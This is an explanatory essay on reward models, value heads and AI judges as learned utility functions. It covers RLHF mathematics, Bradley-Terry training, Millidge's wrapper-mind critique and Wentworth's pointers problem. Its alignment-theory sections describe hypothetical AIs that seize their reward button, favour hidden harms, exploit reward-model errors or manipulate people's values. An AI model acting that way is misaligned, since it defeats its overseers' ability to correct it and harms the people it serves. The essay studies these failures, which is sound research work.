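# Reward models, value heads and AI judges as utility functions over learned features

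## Utility functions, learned features and the pointers problem

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Theorists of artificial intelligence (AI) long pictured an intelligent machine as a planner, which predicts the result of each available action, combined with a utility function, which scores those results. The planner then takes the action with the best score. In this picture, a designer could replace the utility function and have an equally capable machine with a different goal.

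Developers today train large neural networks rather than writing goals into them, and much of that training uses scores. A reward model is a network that learns from human or AI comparisons to give an answer a single score. A value head, or critic, is an output that learns to predict the total future reward from a given state. An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares answers in words. Developers use these scores to adjust the policy, the model that acts or writes answers.

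Some researchers see reward models, value heads and AI judges as learned utility functions. If they are right, much of the theory about utility maximizers applies to systems that people use every day. So does an old worry, called the pointers problem, that the terms in a utility function may not refer to the things people had in mind.

### Utility, reward and value

Utility comes from the theory of rational choice. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that four conditions on a person's preferences are enough to guarantee a utility function. The person can compare any two options, gambles included (completeness). The preferences never run in a circle, from A over B to B over C and back to C over A (transitivity). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles every choice (continuity). And a preference between two gambles survives when someone mixes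 the same third prize into both (independence). Given all four, there is a function *u* such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

E[*u*] = Σ *p*(*o*) · *u*(*o*)

where *p*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o*.

The theorem describes a pattern in preferences and does not require the person or machine to compute *u* anywhere. An agent can behave as though it maximized a utility function even if no part of it represents one. It is also possible for part of a machine to compute scores that the machine does not act to maximize. Much of the disagreement about reward models is about this difference between computing a utility function and behaving as though maximizing one.

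Reward has a different ancestry, in the psychology of animal learning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, reward is a number that reaches the system after it acts. The system's task is to make the expected total as large as possible:

E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Textbooks treat the reward as a fixed part of the environment, like the rules of a game. Beren Millidge (2022), in *AGI will have learnt reward models*, calls this a philosophical mistake because the real world does not come with reward values. In practice, the designers decide what counts as reward.

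In RL, the value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from that state onward. In chess, for example, utility ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Reward is the 1 that a program receives at checkmate, with nothing before it. Value is the program's estimate on move twenty that it has a 70% chance of winning. If the rules changed so that the loser won, the utility and the reward would flip at once, but a learned value function would keep giving its old estimates until somebody retrained it.

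In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert notes that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in RL and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers use both senses without always distinguishing them. Millidge uses "reward function" and "utility function" interchangeably because, he argues, one can design a reward function to represent any finite utility function, and vice versa. This does not harm his argument, but in general a utility function, which ranks outcomes, is different from a reward function, which supplies a signal during training.

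### Hidden states and features

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers, in stages. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes the lists through many layers. Each layer uses simple arithmetic to rewrite every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. A token's list at any stage is called a hidden state, which Lambert describes as "the model's internal representation of the input".

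Training, not a programmer, determines what the numbers in a hidden state represent. It adjusts the network's arithmetic in small steps to improve performance on a task. A network predicts the next word better if it represents, for example, whether the text is in French or whether the speaker is angry, so training tends to produce hidden states that carry this information. Such quantities, which the network learns to compute internally, are called its features. A feature is usually a pattern spread over many of the numbers in a hidden state, rather than a single number.

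Most of a network's parameters are in the trunk, which computes the features. A head is a small final layer that turns those features into an output. A head that gives a single score computes a weighted sum. Suppose the trunk produces the hidden state (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) and the head's weights are (2, −1, 1). The score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same. If nothing in the hidden state distinguishes a true answer from a confident false one, no choice of head weights can make the score depend on the difference. Developers usually train the trunk together with the head, so the features can also change to fit the training data.

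A latent variable is something a model infers but never observes directly, such as whether a person is happy. The model can be in a person's head or in a computer. A feature is a quantity that a network demonstrably computes, and it may or may not estimate a latent variable that a human would recognize.

### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They sample two answers to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. They use these choices to train a reward model *r*(*x*, *y*), which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns one score. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores: P(first over second) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂),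 where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score well, but they subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Lambert writes the full objective as maximizing E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model). The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the starting model to raise its score. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

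The first change Lambert lists from ordinary RL to RLHF is that a reward model replaces the reward function. Designers learn the reward instead of taking it from the environment, which gives them control over it. But RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a leading model. By 2026 the recipes involve many rounds, and for mathematics and code the reward often comes from checking the answer, without a learned scorer. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through large-scale training on checkable problems before a last stage that mixed such problems with preference-based reward models. A theory of reward models as utility functions therefore covers only part of the training that shapes a modern system.

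### Why a utility function for the real world has to be learned

Millidge takes aim at a design that writers on AI safety call a wrapper mind: a planner wrapped around a fixed utility function that no experience can change. His standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. (AIXI is a loose fit, because it takes in its reward through an input channel and has no built-in ranking of world states. The general shape is what matters.)

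The design can be written as a short program loop. The machine takes in an observation, updates its estimate of the state of the world, generates candidate plans, simulates where each plan would lead, scores each simulated future with the utility function, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The scoring step presupposes what Millidge calls a utility oracle, a function that is present in the machine from the start and can assign a consistent number to any state of the world the planner might consider.

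Millidge tries to write a utility function for the stock example of a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. The function's output is easy to specify as a count of paperclips, but its input is hard to specify.

If the utility function takes the machine's observations as input, such as its camera images, the designer has to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like through those cameras, and nobody does. The function also counts only the paperclips the machine can see. Turning away from a heap of them is therefore as bad as destroying it, so the machine does best to stay still and keep looking at the heap rather than leave to make more. The function breaks whenever the machine adds a sensor, improves one or takes one offline for repairs, because the same world then produces different inputs.

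Suppose instead that the function takes the machine's own estimate of the state of the world. This is better because the estimate includes paperclips that are out of sight, and a new camera does no harm so long as the machine learns to translate the new images into the old terms. But the designer has to write a function that reads the machine's internal representations before the machine has learned anything. To count paperclips, the function must pick out whatever pattern will come to represent a paperclip in a mind that does not exist yet and may become far more intelligent than the designer. If the machine later revises its theory of the world and reorganizes its representations, the fixed function keeps reading them in the old way and returns meaningless values.

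Millidge concludes that an agent with a complex goal in a complex world will have to use a learned utility function, *u*_θ(*x*), where *x* is a state and θ is the set of parameters adjusted in training. The function is learned from examples that pair states with utilities, and it has to generalize to states outside those examples. Writing the utility function in human concepts would still require a translation into the machine's concepts, and that translation would probably have to be learned from examples instead.

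The argument does not apply to board games. In chess and Go, everyone knows what winning is and the rules define the pieces and squares, so a programmer can write down the utility function. A planner that looks ahead must still evaluate positions well before the end of the game. IBM's Deep Blue did this with handwritten rules about material and position, and DeepMind's AlphaGo did it with a learned value function. Both approximate a true value that the rules of the game determine, but designers of a general assistant have no such rules to rely on.

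Millidge acknowledges that he cannot prove the impossibility, and the paperclip thought experiment does not cover every possible design. The argument is still convincing that a utility function over states of the real world has to be learned. It is weaker as an argument that a capable agent needs such a function. An agent that plans does need one, to score the futures it imagines. Millidge thinks that agents that have learned directly what to do, without planning, must use learned reward functions too, but they need them only during training. A chatbot trained with RLHF, for example, can answer questions with its reward model switched off.

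The traditional argument that every capable agent has a utility function is the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap until its money is gone. Only consistent preferences prevent this, and under the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, consistent preferences amount to a utility function. Millidge objects that the argument ignores how much computation consistency requires. Keeping preferences consistent over a complex world takes an enormous amount of computation, as does designing a series of trades that exploits the remaining flaws, and an agent that keeps losing to the same trader can stop trading. This seems right, but it also means that the learned function may be inconsistent, giving one outcome different scores under different descriptions, and that the agent's everyday success would not reveal this.

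Millidge argues that learning the utility function has both benefits and risks for safety. Developers can correct a learned function by giving it better data, but it can also drift with new experience or misgeneralize from too few examples, and a planner that searches hard for high scores acts as an adversary, seeking out the function's errors. He also suggests that a planner that exploits these errors will produce incoherent actions, fitted to noise, instead of coherently pursuing an alien goal. This doesn't follow, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score is coherent by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, whatever the score measures. If the paperclip function, far from its training data, measures only how many paperclips appear on camera, then an agent that maximizes it has a stable goal of producing pictures of paperclips.

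### The pointers problem

A separate line of work studies this shift from a thing to the evidence for it. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) imagine that AIXI's programmers press a button whenever the machine does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. But the machine has a better strategy, which is to take control of the button. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the programmers need "stable pointers to what we value", an indirect reference to human values that gives the machine no incentive to tamper with where those values are stored.

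John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, adopted the word "pointer" and asked the more basic question of what human values are about. This question has to be answered before anyone can protect a reference to those values.

He begins by replacing the human being with a textbook agent, free of bias and confusion, so that nobody can blame the difficulty on human irrationality. The agent has a model of the world, made up of variables *X* with arrows of cause and effect between them. It sees some observations *o* and picks the action *a* that maximizes

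E[*u*(*X*) | *o*, do(*a*)]

which is its expected utility, given what it has seen and given that it brings *a* about.

Most of the variables in the model are latent. Eyes register light and ears register vibration, and from these signals the agent infers the trees, cars and other people in its model. Even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The agent cares about the inferred objects and people, and hardly anyone has preferences over patterns of light on the retina.

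The difficulty arises because the agent's utility depends on the true values of the latent variables, not on its estimates of them. People want their friends to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not be as good. The agent may never learn the true values. Someone may hope that a person who vanished ten years ago is living well somewhere, and never find out. Wentworth also imagines paying to have one's name engraved on a plaque that leaves the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician secretly removes the plaque before launch, the customer loses something they cared about and never knows it.

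The agent also doesn't need to calculate its total utility to act on it. If utility is a sum of terms, *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + *f*₃(*X*₃) and so on, and a decision affects only *X*₃, the agent only needs to compare values of *f*₃. This is how a person can care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think of. It also means that the agent has never estimated some of the variables its utility depends on.

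The inputs to the utility function are variables in the agent's model of the world, because that is where trees and happiness are represented as variables. But the agent wants the world itself, not the model, to be a certain way. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another system's model correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model. He adds that it is unclear what "correspond" should mean here.

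Some latent variables in a person's model of the world surely correspond to something real. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different science would notice that studying one tree helps to predict the next. Other latent variables correspond to nothing. Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts, and wants the ghosts to be happy rather than just seem so. Because ghosts don't exist, a machine trying to help this person has nothing in the world to improve, and faking convincing signs of happy ghosts would be poor help.

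Some people who learn that there are no ghosts can drop the matter and keep the rest of their values. The problem is harder for a person whose whole morality depends on ghosts, who cares about honesty and diligence because they please the ancestors. That person would not know what to want in a world without ghosts, and might well distrust their own first reaction to the news.

Wentworth's other main example is a hidden genocide. An AI that is trying to learn a person's values shows them pictures from various possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. The person would hate this, but the pictures rarely show it, so they rank most of those worlds as highly as the peaceful ones. They rank a world low only when a news photograph shows a mass grave. The AI fits the rankings well by concluding that the person objects to mass graves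 in the news, and it then favors worlds where the killing stays hidden. It has learned the person's estimate of their own utility, including the biases in that estimate. As Wentworth notes, this diagnosis assumes that the estimate departs from a true value, and so it assumes that the variable has a referent. It therefore doesn't apply to the ghost example, where the variable has no referent.

Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this problem. They would have to foresee the effects of each action, and their model of the world would have to be accurate enough to get those effects right. The action would also have to make sense within that model, as genetic engineering would not have for a premodern farmer.

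Watching what people choose will not settle it either. Divide the variables into observations *X*_O, actions *X*_A and everything latent, and define a new utility function by averaging over the latent part:

*u*′(*X*_O, *X*_A) = E[*u*(*X*) | *X*_O, *X*_A]

An agent that maximizes *u*′ makes the same choices as one that maximizes *u*. But *u*′ is defined only over what the agent sees and does, not over things in the world such as trees or happy strangers. So no record of behavior, however long, can show whether someone cares about happiness or about the evidence of happiness, and this includes the comparisons used to train a reward model.

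On Wentworth's account, this leaves a machine designed to help a human with two bad options. It can adopt the human's model of the world, in which the human's values make sense, and inherit all of that model's errors. Or it can use its own, better model, in which the variables the human cares about may not exist.

A review that appears with Wentworth's post compares this to De Blanc's "ontological crisis", in which a single agent changes its theory of the world and must carry its utility function over to the new theory. The review also sketches a formal solution. The reward *r* is defined on the states of a fixed, coarse model of the world, and every more detailed theory must come with a map ι from its own states to the coarse ones. The reward of a detailed state *s* is then *r*(ι(*s*)). Such a map is an ontology translation, and it allows an agent to care about latent variables before it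 knows which detailed theory is correct. The drawback is that the agent must always fit the world into the coarse model. The sketch specifies what a translation has to do, but not how to find the right one for a given person and machine.

Demski later separated several difficulties that tend to travel under the one name. In the background is Goodhart's law, in the form of the claim that an approximately correct measure of value almost never survives hard optimization. Then:

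- People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully, and it is unclear what a more accurate evaluation would be.
- A machine might need to pursue human values before it has a full description of them, by way of some compact reference.
- Behavior fits too many utility functions, including some that are exactly wrong, and a preference for simple explanations does not weed these out.
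- The machine may not share the human's concepts. Some psychologists think of depression as a knot of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause, and a machine that sees only the knot has no variable to match the human word.
- The machine may manipulate people into having values that are easier to satisfy.

Wentworth's post is mainly about the mismatch of concepts, though it also touches on the problem of processing power. Demski doubts that the best available translation is the right target. He proposes that the machine use models that, by the human's own standards, track the things the human cares about. For example, a patient can believe that a psychiatrist understands depression better than they do and defer to the psychiatrist's estimate without sharing the theory behind it.

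### The view in four premises

The claim that modern training has brought the utility function back in learned form breaks down into four premises:

1. The system computes one number that ranks outcomes.
2. The number is a function of learned features.
3. The component that computes it is separable: developers can identify it, read it and replace it without changing the rest of the system.
4. Its failures are failures of those features to refer to what people meant.

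The view is assembled from several authors, none of whom defends the whole of it in the works discussed here.

The first premise owes most to the practice of RLHF, but Lambert, one of its best-known expositors, is skeptical of the theory behind it. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, he says RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify a single score, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold. He argues that preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, can be cyclic when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that a single number can't capture. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) likewise argues that a reward function is a poor fit even for one person's values, and that a single reward model for many people who disagree is misspecified from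 the start. These are good objections to calling the score the raters' utility function, but they don't refute the weaker claim that any component that gives each input one number ranks those inputs without cycles, regardless of whose preferences the ranking matches. A more awkward problem for the premise is that it is about outcomes, while a reward model in RLHF scores a piece of text.

Millidge is the clearest source for the second premise. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he describes a reward model as a learned map from the rich internal state of a world-model to a predicted reward. He argues that if an agent represents another creature's pain much as it represents its own, a reward model that has learned only from the agent's own pain will score the other's pain as bad too, so a purely selfish reward produces something like empathy. Whether or not this explains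 empathy in mammals, it shows how much the score depends on what the features group together. *Finding Goals in the World Model* builds on the same idea. It proposes inferring an operator's utility function using a learned world-model, and its utility functions take sequences of the world-model's latent states as input.

The wrapper mind is the purest example of the third premise, because it allows any planner to work with any utility function. Millidge rejects the fixed utility function but still separates the planner from the learned reward model it consults. Lambert's account of RLHF also keeps the reward model outside the policy, in the place the environment has in ordinary RL. Neither arrangement shows that a trained policy's own goals are in the reward model, and researchers disagree about where such a system's values are.

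The concept behind the fourth premise comes from Wentworth. He says that the pointers problem arises for everyday machine learning as well as for idealized agents, but his argument concerns human latent variables in general. The view under examination applies it to the failures of particular reward models. That step needs care, because a score can go wrong in other ways. Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three kinds and illustrate them with traffic control. Suppose the true goal combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which saves fuel. A misweighted reward measures both but gets their relative importance wrong. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. An error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as the highways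 alone. Only the ontological error is plainly a failure to refer. A designer who misjudged the weights still chose the right quantities and can fix the reward without changing its features.

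## Reward models: a score computed from a language model's features

In the traffic example, a designer chooses the quantities to reward and then weights them. A reward model also has quantities and weights, but a single training run usually sets both. How much of the first two premises is true depends on how the reward model is built.

### From a language model to a score

Developers begin with a language model that can already predict text. They remove its last layer, which turns hidden states into probabilities for the next token, and attach a linear head instead. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, gives code for the standard version. The model reads the prompt *x* and the answer *y* as one text, and the head uses only the hidden state at the last token, *h*(*x*, *y*). Since hidden states draw only on earlier tokens, no other can reflect the whole answer. The score is

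*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w* · *h*(*x*, *y*) + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and *b* is a constant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the size of the hidden state as 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, so a head for that model has only 4,097 parameters.

Each training example is a prompt with a chosen answer *y*_c and a rejected answer *y*_r. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss to minimize is

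−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_c) − *r*(*x*, *y*_r))

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls toward zero as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead, and keeps growing as the rejected answer's score pulls ahead. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Its developers kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them. Developers usually go through the data only once, also to avoid overfitting.

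Suppose the hidden state has just three features, which measure whether an answer is correct, flattering and long, and that *b* is zero.

| | Correct | Flattering | Long | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | |
| First answer | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Second answer | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The first answer scores 0.2 higher, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is σ(0.2), or about 0.55. If the rater prefers it, the loss is 0.60, and a training step moves the weights along the difference between the two answers' features, (1, −1, −0.6). After one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the weights are about (1.55, 0.96, 0.47) and the predicted chance is 0.58. The weight on length fell even though length may have had nothing to do with the rater's choice. Only other comparisons between answers that differ in length and little else can correct this weight.

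The same training step also changes the trunk. Moving the first answer's hidden state in the direction of the weights also lowers the loss, so training increases all three of its features, including the one for flattery, even though the answer contains no flattery. A feature that began as a measure of flattery can drift toward measuring whatever raters prefer. The feature names are only for illustration, because the numbers in a real hidden state are unlabeled.

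Some developers freeze the trunk and train only the head, so the features stay fixed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem that a linear head on fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater prefers the same one. Suppose that length is the only feature, and that every rater likes a 500-word answer best, a 50-word answer next and a 100-word answer least. The best linear head gives longer answers higher scores, which gets two of the three pairs right but puts the 100-word answer above the 50-word one. Training the trunk makes this less of a limitation, because the network can compute new features, but one set of parameters still has to fit all the comparisons.

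### How much comparisons can reveal

A reward model can fit every comparison without recovering the raters' own scores, because different scores can produce the same choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the scores remains even with unlimited data and raters whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states, earning a reward *R* at each step, and raters compare whole trajectories by their total discounted reward.

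Comparisons of complete trajectories then determine the reward function, with two exceptions. The first is the reward for steps that the agent can never reach, because those steps never appear in a comparison. The second is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from state *s* to state *s*′, where Φ assigns a number to every state and the same number to all starting states. Along a trajectory, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the added terms cancel except for the starting state's −Φ(*s*₀). Every total therefore shifts by the same amount, and no comparison changes.

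The result depends on the raters making mistakes. If they never erred, their choices would reveal the order of the totals but not the sizes of the gaps. A gap is small, for example, when raters pick the worse option 45% of the time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred the sizes from gambles instead. If a person is indifferent between a middling outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst, the middling outcome's utility is halfway between the other two. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over gambles would also determine the reward, apart from its scale and the two exceptions above. But the standard comparisons in RLHF contain no gambles, so the gaps between scores come only from how often raters choose each answer.

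This means the gaps measure how much raters agree, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, and 99% prefer an answer with a safe drug dose to one with a fatal dose. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these preferences gives both pairs a gap of 4.6 points. RLHF then maximizes the expected score, as if the gaps had come from choices between gambles. On that scale, removing the typo for certain is worth a 90% chance of the fatal dose. A real reward model may space these answers more sensibly because it generalizes from many comparisons, but the loss doesn't require it to.

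Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the loss from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. The margin was larger for stronger preferences, which trained the reward model to score strongly preferred answers further above the rejected ones. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

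Comparisons have an advantage over learning from behavior. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for the two states have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so an agent's choices don't reveal which reward function it has. But in a new environment where the action always leads to the second state, the first function gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred from behavior can take almost any value wherever the new environment works differently. Comparing trajectories removes this ambiguity because the rater sees which state followed the action. Comparisons still don't determine the reward for steps that never occurred in the first environment, so the learned reward for those steps depends on how the network happens to generalize.

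### A free constant for every prompt

Raters in Skalse and colleagues' setting can compare trajectories with different starting states, which puts all the totals on one scale. In RLHF the prompt is the starting state, and raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. If *r*(*x*, *y*) fits the data, then so does *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*), for any function *c* of the prompt. Adding a single constant to a utility function is harmless because it shifts every outcome equally. But when each prompt can have its own constant, the data only determine how answers to the same prompt compare, not how answers to different prompts compare. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition that comparisons determine the difference between two items only if a chain of comparisons links them. If raters compare code only with other code, the data cannot show whether a good program is better than a good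 poem.

For training a policy this makes no difference in theory. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Adding *c*(*x*) multiplies the figure for every answer to the prompt by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt is equally unaffected. But the planner that Millidge describes has to compare futures of every sort. If an agent could choose which questions it would face next, arbitrary constants could decide where it went.

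The constants are less arbitrary in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had six reward models score 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, kept the 30% that each model scored highest, and checked how helpful human raters had found them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the selected answers averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This keeps the ranking of answers within each prompt but removes most of the information about differences between prompts. The average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

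The raw scores therefore contained information that the comparisons had not required. Two models trained on pairwise preferences, which do not determine the constants, had the largest losses. The scores probably contain this information because the same weights score every prompt. A feature that marks a vague or evasive answer to one question also lowers the score of a vague answer to another, even if no rater compares the two. This depends on how the networks generalize and could fail for unfamiliar prompts.

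A reward model that is better at ranking answers to the same prompt may be worse at comparing answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a term in the loss that tied each prompt's average score to its average human rating. In their larger models, the version without the term ranked 76.1% of same-prompt pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the version with it, but the answers it selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower. A benchmark that tests only same-prompt pairs would give the higher score to the model that is worse at selecting answers across prompts.

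One way to fix the scale from the start is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory permits such comparisons, and argues that they can make annotations more accurate. Another way is to label answers one at a time, which works when there is a definite standard. For instance, an outcome reward model learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect and predicts the probability that a solution is correct. A prediction of 0.9 has the same intended meaning for every problem, but it doesn't measure how much the problem matters.

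### Raters who disagree

A reward model's scores cannot represent preferences that form a cycle, as people's can. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes these cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons. Suppose a rater prefers shorter answers unless the longer one is much more accurate, and a short answer is 60% accurate, a medium one 70% and a long one 80%. The rater picks short over medium and medium over long, because the gain in accuracy is small each time. The rater then picks long over short because that gain is large, so no set of scores can reproduce all three choices.

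A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair when the real split is two to one. Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that, without ties, some reward function agrees with every majority choice if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. In their simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among rankings of three answers gave a cycle. They also prove that, if raters draw their rankings at random in a certain way, a cycle becomes almost certain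 as the number of answers grows.

This is less of a problem for reward models than it sounds, because one cycle among thousands of answers is enough to satisfy the theorem, and a score can still be right about nearly all the pairs. The 6% comes from simulated populations, so it doesn't estimate how often real raters form cycles.

The way Bradley-Terry training settles ordinary disagreement is a bigger difficulty, because it needs no cycle. Suppose people rank three jokes:

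| Share of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 50% | Bold, mild, dull |
| 5% | Bold, dull, mild |
| 40% | Mild, dull, bold |
| 5% | Dull, mild, bold |

A 55% majority prefers the bold joke to the mild one, but the mild joke gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and no limits on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The bold joke wins 55% of its comparisons with the other two. The mild joke wins 45% against the bold one and 90% against the dull one, an average of 67.5%. If the dull joke were removed from the data, the bold joke would score higher.

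If developers instead reduce each pair to its majority verdict before training, as many do, the bold joke wins both its comparisons and ranks first again. The raters are the same in all three cases, but the ranking changes with which answers the developers sample and how they process the labels, neither of which belongs in anyone's utility function. Similarly, including ten paraphrases of one answer in the data can shift the scores of the other answers.

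Comparisons also don't measure the average strength of people's preferences. Suppose a third of raters favor answer A by 10 points on their own scales, and the rest favor answer B by 1.1 points. The first group almost always picks A. The second group, being less sure, picks A a quarter of the time. The answers split the comparisons evenly, just as they would if everybody were indifferent, even though raters score A 2.6 points higher on average.

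Disagreement of this kind is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels in two datasets and found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Carelessness explains only some of this. Differences over how long an answer should be played a part in about four in ten of the disagreements examined, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. One of the paper's reward models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one and 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, so the gap gave little indication that people were divided.

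Aggregate results can hide disagreement between annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref and found that the two groups disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked six language models identically. Errors on individual items can cancel out in a leaderboard, but a reward model has to score each item.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses range from stable preferences to answers they give only because the task requires one. If so, a reward model trained on these responses is partly fitted to answers that don't reflect the raters' values.

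Other designs keep more of the information. Zhang and colleagues trained models that output a distribution of scores for each answer, which made them better at distinguishing pairs that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which scores pairs of answers instead of single answers. Swapping the two answers flips the sign of the score, and the model can represent cyclic preferences. Nash learning from human feedback also avoids giving each answer a single score. It trains a policy to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival policy. When preferences form a cycle, the best such policy varies its answers. These methods show that training on preferences does not require anything like a utility function, though the most common method uses one.

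### A score for a text

The first premise is about outcomes, but a reward model scores a text. Suppose two people ask the same question about a painkiller and receive the same answer. The painkiller cures one person's headache and injures the other, who has a kidney disease that the prompt does not mention. The reward model gives both cases the same score because the text is the same. At best, the score estimates the average utility of sending this text, based on the raters' guesses about what would happen next. It therefore corresponds to Wentworth's *u*′, which covers only what an agent observes and does, rather than to *u*.

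The usual mathematics of RLHF also omits an answer's effects on the world. Liu, Shi and Sun note that many methods treat each prompt as an independent situation and the whole answer as a single action. In this setup, the answer is rewarded immediately and has no later consequences. That is close to true for a poem, since most of what the user wants is in the text, but it is much less adequate for medical advice or a computer program that will run for years.

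Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the mismatch to the fields that RLHF borrows from. Control theory, which supplied much of the mathematics of RL, dealt with problems such as minimizing the energy a physical system uses, where success is clearly defined in a way that human preferences are not. They therefore treat a reward model as a target for optimization rather than an accurate representation of human values. It seems right to read the first premise the same way. A reward model ranks the possible answers to a prompt, and a policy can be trained to produce answers that rank higher, but calling the model a utility function over outcomes adds a claim about the world that neither the data nor the loss supports.

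### Can the score be broken into parts?

The second premise is true by construction, since the head computes the score from *h*(*x*, *y*) and training produces *h*. But a linear head doesn't justify reading the score as a sum of points for honesty, clarity and so on. Suppose we replace the features "correct" and "flattering" in the earlier example with their sum and their difference, and give these weights of 1.25 and 0.25. Every answer keeps its old score, but neither new feature stands for correctness. In the extreme case, the trunk could compute the entire score and store it in a single number, which the head would copy. The formula would still be linear, but it wouldn't show how the network reached the score.

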